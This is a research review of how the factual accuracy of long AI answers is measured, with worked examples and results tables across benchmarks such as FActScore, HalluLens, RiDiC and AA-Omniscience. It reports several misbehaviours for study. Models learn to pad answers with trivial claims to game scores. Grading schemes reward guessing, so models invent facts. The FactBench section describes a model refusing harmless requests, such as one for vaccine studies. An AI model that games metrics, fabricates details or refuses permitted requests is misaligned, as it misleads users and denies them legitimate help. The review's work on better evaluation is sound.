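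CORE sits between the splitter and the judge and selects which claims to check. It gives each claim a weight w and picks the set with the highest total weight, on two conditions. No selected claim may imply another, which removes repeats, and enough of the selected claims must follow from the original text. The weight measures how much a claim adds to a list of trivial statements h, such as "Marten is a person" or "Marten is famous":

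w(claim) = the smallest value of −log P(claim | h) over all h in the list

If a trivial statement makes the claim certain, P is 1 and the weight is zero. If it makes the claim only 10% likely, the weight is about 2.3. "Marten was a cyclist" implies "Marten was an athlete", so CORE can keep only one, normally the cyclist claim because it is harder to guess. In the padding test, the falsified biographies never scored higher than the originals once CORE had filtered the claims.

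Jiang and colleagues show that CORE resists two particular tricks, but they did not compare its scores with human ones because they consider human labels for factual precision too hard to obtain. On ordinary answers, CORE removes redundant claims but usually changes the score only slightly. In *DnDScore* (2024), it left an average of 19 to 25 claims per text, and the scores changed by almost four percent for one way of preparing the claims and by at most two percent for the others. CORE is therefore most useful when developers train a model to raise its score, since the model can learn the tricks on its own during training.

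### False, contradicted and unmentioned

A claim is false if it doesn't match the facts. It is contradicted if the evidence states something incompatible with it, and unmentioned if the evidence doesn't settle whether it is true. FActScore and VeriScore count both contradicted and unmentioned claims as "not supported", which readers tend to take to mean "false".

An unsupported claim is usually one that the sources don't mention. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from various kinds of answers with the top Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and conflicted with one another on 2.2%. For the other 40%, at least part of the claim was neither supported nor contradicted. That means the results contradicted only nine of the 144 claims they didn't support. Some claims were too vague to check, and others joined two things that no result mentioned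 together, such as the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The annotators saw only titles and short extracts, so the full pages might have supported or contradicted some of these claims.

This matters most for obscure entities, because less text exists to support a true claim about them. Suppose that a judge makes no mistakes, p is the share of a model's claims that are true, and c is the share of those true claims that the evidence source contains. Then:

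measured precision = p × c

Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true for famous and obscure people alike, and Wikipedia contains 98% of the true claims about famous people but 70% of those about obscure people. The model would then score 88% on famous people and 63% on obscure people, entirely because Wikipedia's pages on obscure people are shorter.

Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims and found web support for only three, which suggests that this effect was modest in 2023. It grows as models improve, as does the harm from a judge's wrong rejections. If c is 95% and 97% of a model's claims are true, 7.9% of its claims are marked unsupported, and more than three in five of those are true. Most of a very accurate model's "errors" may therefore be facts that the source leaves out.

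Penalising only contradicted claims would be worse. If Wikipedia doesn't mention Marten's death, it can't contradict an invented date, so a model could make up details without penalty about anything the source doesn't cover. A better option is to report contradicted and unmentioned claims separately, as VeriFact's three labels allow. If the source and the judge are reliable, the contradicted share is the lowest possible error rate, and the two shares together are the highest. In Song and colleagues' sample, that range is about 3% to 45%. It will often be wide for obscure entities too, because the evidence can settle so little about them.

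Checking claims against a different source can also change how systems rank. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares methods for making models more accurate. Checking biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article, instead of the evidence first retrieved, lowered precision by about twenty points for the methods that produce long answers and changed the ranking. Longer answers probably contain more details that an encyclopedia article omits.

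### Two people with one name

Web search finds more evidence than a single Wikipedia page, but some of it may be about a different person with the same name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has a swimmer of that name who was born in 1936 and an American football figure of that name who died in 1970. The biography merges them into one man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because every claim in it has support somewhere in Wikipedia.

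Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages. They gave the models five retrieved passages to write from, so the results show how well a model keeps its sources apart and not what it remembers. To score the answers, they changed FActScore in two ways. Their version, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one Wikipedia page and checks the group's claims against that page only. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

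| Writer | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama beat Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but lost by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which produces supported claims, but it merged details about different people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order, though it scored Llama eight points too high.

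Adding identifying details to each claim helps only partly. Gunjal and Durrett tried it on 726 claims from this dataset, counting a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for the original claims, 73.4% after rewriting with SAFE's method, and 74.7% with their own method. For claims that annotators had marked unsupported, the figures were 22.4%, 31.9% and 38.8%.

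The original FActScore test mostly avoids the problem of shared names because, as Jiang and colleagues note, it includes only people whose names lead to a single Wikipedia page. In a web search for a little-known person with a common name, however, most results may be about namesakes, and there may be no Wikipedia page to match the claims to. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student. To check the student's biography, an evaluator would first have to work out which profiles and publications belong to the same person.

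### How reliable the judges are

Researchers usually validate an automatic judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which assumes that the labels are right. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE was evaluated only on FActScore's biographies. The human labels for those biographies record what annotators found in Wikipedia. If SAFE finds support elsewhere on the web for a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't support, its verdict will be correct but differ from the label, so agreement with the labels understates SAFE's accuracy in such cases. Because the comparison covers only biographies, it also can't show how well SAFE handles LongFact's broader questions.

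Human labels also contain plain mistakes. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 pairs of a document and a statement from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They used language models to find cases where a judge disagreed with the human label and gave plausible reasons, and reviewed those 344 cases by hand. The label was wrong in 117 and the judge in 68. The other 159 were ambiguous, for instance because a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname of Manchester United. About 16% of the collection was mislabelled or ambiguous. Removing or correcting these cases moved MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, from second to fifth place among nine judges. The review could not find errors that the models shared with the annotators, so the true number of errors may be higher.

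Newer model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast matched one annotator on 90–95% of claims and another, who labelled a different sample, on 80–90%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstated claims more strictly.

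The choice of judge still makes a large difference. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator checked 492 sentences from summaries against the source documents. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. These judges were given the right document, but an evaluator of long answers has to find its evidence first, which adds another chance of error. Judges also disagree about short answers. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a second judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions.

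Despite its faults, splitting an answer into claims seems to work better than asking a judge for one overall verdict. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) damaged correct answers by known amounts and tested whether the scores fell to match. Scores from methods that split the answer into parts tracked the damage more closely than single verdicts did. But planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, and the evaluators in this test had a correct answer to compare with.

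### Errors that change the order of models

Scoring errors do little harm to a comparison between models if they affect every model's claims at about the same rate. For example, a judge that is somewhat too strict with every model lowers all the scores but mostly preserves their order. Lage and Ostermann found this pattern when they replaced both the splitter and the judge.

Measurement errors can change the ranking of models when they affect some models more than others. Gaps in the evidence source penalise models that give more detail. Splitting answers into claims badly penalises models that write complicated sentences, as GPT-4's fall to third place suggests. Checking claims one at a time favours a model that copies facts accurately but mixes up the people they describe, and counting trivial claims favours a model that pads its answers with them. An error of five points can't reverse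 a lead of thirty, but it can easily reverse the lead of two points that often separates the best current models.

Comparing one model's scores on famous and obscure entities is riskier than comparing two models on the same obscure entities. When two models write about the same people at similar length, gaps in the source affect both scores roughly equally, so part of the error cancels. But the source covers obscure people less fully than famous ones, so a model's lower score on obscure people reflects both gaps in its knowledge and gaps in the source.

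## How scores treat missing facts and refusals to answer

Even with a flawless judge and a complete evidence source, a model could raise its factual precision by saying less. If the biography of Ilse Marten said only "Ilse Marten was a cyclist", its precision would rise from 60% to 100%, but the reader would learn almost nothing. Declining the request would not change the model's FActScore.

Real answers show a milder form of the same pattern. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that longer answers have lower precision, and tested three explanations. Early errors might lead to later ones, the growing text might make the model less accurate, or the model might run out of facts it can state reliably and move on to ones it gets wrong more often. The third explanation accounted for most of the decline. Stopping early therefore raises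 precision without any improvement in the model's knowledge. The gain is probably largest for obscure entities, because the model runs out of reliable facts about them sooner.

### Coverage and F1@K

Measuring coverage, the share of required facts that an answer includes, normally takes a list of those facts. For LongFact, Jerry Wei and colleagues found a way to estimate it without one. They chose a number K of supported claims that a full answer should reach, and combined coverage with precision in a score called F1@K, which later work such as *FactAlign* (2024) adopted. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then:

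precision = S / (S + N)

coverage = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. Once the number of supported claims, S, reaches K, further claims can't raise coverage. In the invented example, a good short biography of Marten has twelve facts, so K is 12. The table shows what happens if the model keeps only claims above a certain confidence.

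| Claims kept | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Coverage | F1@12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 | 4 | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Confidence of at least 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Confidence of at least 0.65 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Only "Marten was a cyclist" | 1 | 0 | 100% | 8% | 0.15 |

Precision alone would rank the one-claim biography joint first, but F1@12 ranks it last. F1@12 gives the highest score to the version with seven claims, which removes three errors without losing any true claims.

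Guessing can still raise a model's F1@K. As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K). An extra claim always adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if the evidence supports it. The extra claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1@K. Since F1@K can't exceed 1, a model with fewer than K supported claims never improves its expected score by leaving out a claim that is more likely true than false, and it often does so by adding one that is probably false. The seven-claim biography scores 0.63, so adding any claim with a probability above about 0.32 would raise its expected score. The claim that Marten later taught qualifies, at 0.35, but it is false, and adding it would lower the actual score to 0.60.

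### Who sets K

The evaluator chooses K, usually one value for a whole benchmark. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used K = 32 for questions written from Wikipedia pages. Two older models they tested, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, had nearly the same F1@32, about 58.5%. Haiku had higher precision (65%, compared with 57% for Sonnet), while Sonnet had higher coverage (65%, compared with 59% for Haiku). A reader who cares more about errors than omissions would prefer Haiku, but the combined score doesn't show this difference.

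Liu and colleagues object that a fixed K overstates coverage for simple questions and understates it for complex ones. It also unfairly lowers scores for answers about obscure entities, which is where it most encourages guessing. If only five facts about a person appear in any source, an answer that states exactly those five has a coverage of 5/32, or 16%, and an F1@32 of 0.27. By the rule above, adding a made-up detail would then raise the expected score if the detail had even a 14% chance of passing as supported.

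Coverage at a given K also doesn't depend on which facts an answer includes. Twelve trivial claims about Marten would give full coverage at K = 12, even if none mentioned the national title.

### Lists of expected facts

The alternative is to give each question its own list of facts. Liu and colleagues did this for FactRBench, a benchmark of 1,096 questions. For 649 questions that users had asked chatbots, they collected answers from four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B), checked the claims against web search results and combined the supported ones into a list for each question. The other 447 questions came from moderated Reddit forums on science, history, engineering and economics, and their lists came from human answers with more than 35 upvotes. The benchmark excludes questions with too many acceptable answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants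 in Tokyo.

Checking an answer against a list of facts can reveal omissions that precision does not measure. For example, when asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country had no federally mandated official language. Every claim was correct, so precision was 100%, but the answer gave no reasons, and its coverage was 34%.

The next table gives results in percent for four of the twelve models, all from 2024.

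| Model | Precision, chatbot questions | Coverage, chatbot questions | Precision, Reddit questions | Coverage, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.5 | 70.7 | 79.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.1 | 62.8 | 79.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 12.7 |

On the chatbot questions, the first three models are almost equal in precision but up to 14 points apart in coverage. Part of that gap comes from the method, since GPT-4o and a Gemini 1.5 model helped write the lists and Qwen didn't. On the Reddit questions, the three are within a point of each other, and their coverage is very low, probably because several people answering the same question mention many different things, and a good answer doesn't have to include them all.

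Coverage thus depends heavily on who wrote the list. A list pooled from models is especially weak for obscure entities, because it leaves out any fact that none of the four models produced, and omitting such a fact doesn't lower any model's score.

### Refusing too often

A model that declines a whole request leaves out every fact at once. This is a fault only if the model could have answered. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, studied this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They chose prompts that had led earlier models to make many bad claims, and sorted them into three tiers of difficulty. To select the prompts, they added up the unsupported claims in each answer, counted undecidable ones as half, and divided the total by the square root of the number of verifiable claims. Marten's biography would get 4/√10, or 1.3. A biography twice as long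 with the same precision would get 1.8, so this measure penalises length more than precision does. They used it only to select prompts and scored the models by ordinary precision.

Precision does not account for refusals, so Fatahi Bayat and colleagues counted them separately. They used GPT-4 Turbo to identify refusals because keyword rules proved unreliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly 10% of the prompts in the hardest tier, far more than the other three models compared. The researchers read its refusals and found no valid reason for 25% of them. For example, it treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccine doses as a request for medical advice. Unjustified refusals therefore affected only about 2 or 3% of the hardest prompts.

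The other refusals may have been sensible, but they also affect the comparison. Gemini's precision in the hardest tier was 73.8%, the second highest of the four models. Counting each refusal as zero would lower it to about 67%, which could put Gemini last.

### Questions about things that do not exist

An evaluator can test whether a model declines when it should by asking about something that doesn't exist, since any description of it must be made up. Bang and colleagues do this in HalluLens with two sets of invented names. They made 8,000 by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, as in "Penapis lusitanica". They used language models to generate another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products, and confirmed with a web search that these were unused. A judge then decided whether each answer treated the thing as real.

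A model could pass this test by declining to answer every question. HalluLens guards against that with 5,000 short questions written from Wikipedia pages, which it assumes all the models saw in training. The table gives results for six of the 13 models, which date from 2024. The last column averages the results for the two sets of names.

| Model | Declined Wikipedia questions (%) | Treated made-up things as real (%) |
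|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 83.5 |

Models that rarely declined real questions also tended to describe imaginary things, so much of the difference between models seems to come from a general readiness to answer. That doesn't explain all of it, because Qwen did better than Claude 3 Haiku on both tests. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. A made-up Latin name looks just like the name of a rare species, which suggests that models have most trouble telling imaginary things from obscure ones.

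HalluLens counts every refusal of a Wikipedia question as an error. This is too strict, because a model may retain little of a page it saw in training, and declining to answer is then the honest response. For long-form questions, HalluLens avoids this problem by leaving out the more obscure half of the pages, where models would often decline. Its long-form scores are therefore weak evidence of how models handle obscure entities.

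Some later models do far better with made-up names. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe. GPT-5 identified 97.5% as unknown and the much smaller GPT-5 nano 99.5%, while Llama 3.2 3B identified 8% as unknown. The prompt offered "NA" as a reply for unknown species, which probably made the test easier than an open request for a description.

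### The argument that grading rewards guessing

The 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that grading rewards guessing has five steps:

1. A right-or-wrong grader gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
2. An unsure model still has some candidate answer with a chance of being right.
3. The expected score for giving that answer equals its chance of being right, which is above zero. Declining earns exactly zero, so guessing always has the higher expected score.
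4. Most influential benchmarks grade this way.
5. Developers choose data, methods and models by benchmark scores, so development favours models that guess.

The first three steps are arithmetic. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing scores higher on average than leaving a blank. For the fourth step, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to rate answers on a ten-point scale, and under its guidelines an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that is partly made up.

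The fifth step is less certain, because OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was slightly below o4-mini's. Accuracy scores evidently don't force developers to build models that guess, though they make models that decline to answer look worse. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the main benchmarks should change, because adding special hallucination tests won't help much while those benchmarks still reward guessing.

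### How much a wrong answer should cost

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets L / (1 + L) equal to t, which gives:

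L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold t of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 points for 75%.) With t = 0 there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy. Giving t points for an abstention and zero for an error creates the same incentive, because subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t produces the scores of the penalty scheme.

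Kalai and colleagues designed this scoring rule for single questions, but it can also score the separate claims about Marten. With a penalty of 1, the full biography gets 6 − 4 = 2 points, the seven-claim version 5 and the four-claim version 4. With a penalty of 3, they get −6, 3 and 4, so the shortest version is best. Unlike F1@K, the rule doesn't require an estimate of how much there is to know, which makes it fairer to obscure entities, but someone still has to choose t.

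The second part of the remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. Some school exams do this so that students can decide when to guess. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do best under every penalty by adjusting how readily it guesses. Otherwise, a cautious model does well under some penalties and a bold model under others.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree, to see whether the score would make it look worth adopting.

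| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Same, with safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors for every model, but it looked harmful when models were scored on accuracy and useful when the score included the penalty. Most of this reversal came from the penalty itself, since the safeguard also helped when graders applied the penalty without mentioning it in the prompt. Stating the penalty in the prompt had a separate benefit, raising GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18.

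### Objections

One objection is that models may not follow the stated rule. In the SimpleQA test, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Abstaining more is also different from applying a particular threshold, as the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out. The reply is that the test is meant to reveal such failures, and that training may correct them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier training method failed to produce different behaviour for different targets, and presents one that does.

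Another objection to stating a confidence threshold in a test is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with an unstated rule have an advantage here, because a model might obey a stated threshold perfectly and still misjudge the stakes when nobody mentions them. They point out that a made-up acronym expansion does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and a test that states its penalty doesn't measure whether a model can tell these cases apart.

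Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not eliminate the issue, because some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. Right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. This argument is especially strong for obscure people, because many such facts about them are missing.

The hardest problem for long answers is that the scheme has only three outcomes: right, wrong and abstained. The 2025 paper suggests treating an answer with any falsehood as wrong, but acknowledges that grading errors by degree would be more natural. Under the suggested rule, a biography with one error in thirty claims would count the same as one that is entirely invented. Scoring each claim separately, as with Marten, solves this but still provides no way to score a hedge such as "possibly died in 1988".

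### How two models can both lead AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of short factual questions, shows how much the choice of score matters. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge sorts the replies into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstained. Three scores follow:

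accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score is the score under the penalty scheme with t = 0.5, multiplied by 100. In 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, appeared in October 2026. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 had both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore got 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%. Because the accuracy and net score are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

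The same arithmetic works for the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) published all three numbers. On the older question set, the model had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. It therefore got 23.8% of questions wrong, which gives a net score of 43.4, compared with the published score of 43.

Fable has a higher net score than Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gemini has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Fable's rate of 57% means that when it lacks the right answer, it guesses more often than not, though only about 13% of the answers it commits to are wrong. Gemini almost never guesses, and it gets at most 4% of all questions wrong. Its net score implies that it answers no more than about 66% correctly, so it must leave at least three in ten without a full answer.

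A model that knows very little can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier edition, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Which leader is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. A hypothetical model with Gemini's rate of 4% and an accuracy of 60% would get 4% of the remaining 40% of questions wrong, or 1.6% of all questions. It would score 58 to Fable's 67 with a penalty of 1, and 55 to Fable's 43 with a penalty of 3. The order changes at a penalty of about 1.8, or a threshold of 65%. This calculation assumes Fable's answers stay the same, but Fable might guess less if the prompt announced the higher penalty.

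## How obscurity is measured and how far accuracy falls with it

How accurately a model answers questions about an entity depends largely on how much of its training text covered that entity. Most developers keep this text private, so outside researchers usually rely on substitute measures such as Wikipedia page views. These measures agree only loosely, so a finding about "obscure" entities depends partly on which measure the researchers used to select them.

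### Stand-ins for obscurity

The closest proxy for an entity's obscurity is how often it appears in a large body of text similar to what models train on. Min and colleagues used such counts and Wikipedia page views to sort people into five levels, from very rare to very frequent. Counting mentions takes a lot of work because software must decide which entity each mention refers to when several share a name. Page views are easier to get, and most benchmarks rely on them, but they measure how often people look something up, which can differ from how much has been written about it. Other measures available from Wikipedia are the number of links to a page from other pages, the number of edits and the page's length.

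Obscurity can also be measured by the number of statements Wikidata holds about an entity, such as a birthplace or an award. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) used this count to choose entities for a test of how well models turn such statements into sentences. About a fifth of entities account for some 80% of all the statements, and the researchers classed the rest as long-tail, with a separate cut-off for each category, such as artists. By this rule, the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel is long-tail, while London and Google are not.

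Researchers also measure how surprising an entity's name is to a language model. They use perplexity, which for a name of n tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log P(token | earlier tokens in the name))

If the model gives every token in the name a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Draetta and colleagues found that names of long-tail entities tended to have higher perplexity, so the two measures broadly agree. Perplexity needs no outside data, but it partly reflects how unusual the name is. The name of an unknown cyclist called John Smith might have lower perplexity than that of a famous cyclist with a rare surname.

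*The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures on the rivers, natural disasters and car models that have English Wikipedia pages. For rivers, English page views, edits and incoming links all correlated above 0.7 with one another. For disasters, the highest correlation was 0.68, between English links and views. English and Chinese page views had a correlation of 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but just 0.16 for disasters. An earthquake that English readers rarely look up may therefore be well known to Chinese readers, and a model trained on a lot of Chinese text may be accurate about it.

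### The first results on biographies

In the human study by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the most frequent people to 16% for the rarest. The study spread 183 people over five frequency levels, so each figure is imprecise because it is based on fewer than 40 biographies. But the other two systems also did worse on obscure people.

Gaps in Wikipedia can explain only a small part of such a large fall. If 80% of ChatGPT's claims had been true at every level of rarity, a score of 16% for the rarest people would mean that Wikipedia lacked four-fifths of the true claims about them. About three-quarters of the unsupported claims would then have been true, but the researchers found support on the web for only three in 30.

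*Anchored Decoding* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger, newer model. It used the same frequency levels to score biographies by Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and precision was substantially lower for rare and very rare people than for frequent ones.

### Entities that people ask chatbots about

Everyone in the FActScore study has a Wikipedia page, but users also ask about things that don't. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took 7,917 names from real chatbot conversations, ranging from Nigeria to the Jeyam Driving School. Of these, 52% had no Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models for a paragraph about each entity and checked the claims against pages from the top ten Google results.

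The strict score gives a model one point if every claim in its answer is supported, and zero otherwise, including when the model declines to answer. All eight models in the comparison scored lower on entities without a Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most. Models without search also scored lower as the perplexity of the entity's name increased. These drops reflect refusals as well as errors, since a model that sensibly declined to describe an unknown company got the same zero as one that invented its history.

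On the 5,891 entities that all five leading models described, GPT-4o had a precision of 95.1%, but only 39.7% of its answers were free of unsupported claims. Some of those claims were probably not real mistakes. The researchers reviewed the unsupported claims that three models made about 50 entities and found that in 19–27% of cases, the judge had misread the evidence or the retrieval step had missed the relevant passage.

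### RiDiC

Zhao and colleagues sorted their entities by obscurity only after collecting them, whereas Braslavski and colleagues built obscurity into the design of RiDiC, a set of 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They ranked each class by English Wikipedia page views in 2024 and divided the ranking into three tiers, each with a third of the class's views. A few entities draw so many views that the top tiers contain only 20 disasters, 81 rivers and 267 car models. Among rivers, the Yangtze is in the top tier, the Medjerda in the middle and the Pequonnock at the bottom. Most entities in the test come from the bottom tier.

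GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then described every entity. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the English answers into claims and judged each claim against the five best-matching paragraphs of the entity's Wikipedia page. The table shows the resulting precision. For the last column, the judge could also use paragraphs from other pages that Wikipedia's search returned for the entity's name.

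| Entities | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | GPT-5, more evidence pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, top tier | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Rivers, middle tier | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Rivers, bottom tier | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Disasters, top tier | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Disasters, middle tier | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Disasters, bottom tier | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
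| Cars, top tier | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Cars, middle tier | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Cars, bottom tier | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

When claims were checked against the entity's own page, every model's accuracy fell with each step down in popularity. GPT-5's fell less than the small models' did, but the share of its claims about rivers that were supported still dropped from 0.74 to 0.50. Its answers averaged 30 claims for famous rivers and 27 for obscure ones, so the number of unsupported claims in a typical answer rose from about 8 to about 14.

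The type of entity also affects accuracy, but its effect is hard to separate from that of obscurity. Rivers had the lowest overall scores in RiDiC, while places were among the easiest subjects in WildHallucinations, probably because chatbot users ask about places like Nigeria and Sichuan and seldom about small rivers. Popularity in 2024 is also an imperfect measure of how much an older model's training text covers an entity. The 2024 Spanish floods are in the middle popularity tier, but Llama-3-8B's training text ends in March 2023, according to Zhao and colleagues.

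### How the evidence affects the size of the fall

Adding evidence pages narrowed the gap between famous and obscure entities. The gap between GPT-5's scores for the top and bottom tiers shrank from 24 points to 13 on rivers, from 25 to 14 on disasters and from 14 to 8 on cars. Most of the change came from lower scores for famous entities. For obscure entities, the small models' scores rose by one to five points in all three classes, while GPT-5's rose only on rivers.

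The lower scores for famous entities are probably the judge's errors. It should accept a claim if any one paragraph supports it, so adding evidence shouldn't turn a supported claim into an unsupported one. But the judge receives only five paragraphs, and text from the extra pages can displace the one that supports the claim. The gains for obscure entities are more believable, because their own pages leave out so much. For instance, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard had brought heavy rainfall, and the judge found support for this only after Braslavski and colleagues added the search results. The larger falls, measured on the entity's own page, may therefore be closer to the truth than the smaller ones.

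River lengths provide a separate check, since they don't depend on a judge's reading of a page. The researchers extracted the length from each English answer with a simple text pattern and compared it with the length in Wikidata. The average errors, as a percentage of the Wikidata length, were:

| Model | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 11% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 21% | 80% |
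| GPT-5 | 10% | 4% | 17% |

Obscure rivers tend to be shorter, which inflates percentage errors. A 20 km error is 2% of the length of a 1,000 km river but 40% of a 50 km one. But the errors in kilometres grew as well. GPT-5's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, rose from 51 km in the top tier to 99 km in the bottom one. GPT-5 also left out the length more often than the small models. In the bottom tier, the researchers could compare GPT-5's length for 420 rivers and Qwen's for 507.

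The reference lengths also contain errors. Wikidata gave the Chicago River a length of 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave 156. A few such mismatches could explain why GPT-5 seems to do worse on famous rivers than on moderately popular ones.

### The Chinese results

Braslavski and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese for the entities that have a Chinese Wikipedia page. All the models scored lower than in English. GPT-5's overall precision was 0.38 on rivers (0.55 in English), 0.40 on disasters (0.66) and 0.42 on cars (0.67). The small models again lost about half their precision between the top and bottom tiers. GPT-5 lost much less, and on disasters it did slightly better in the middle tier than in the top one.

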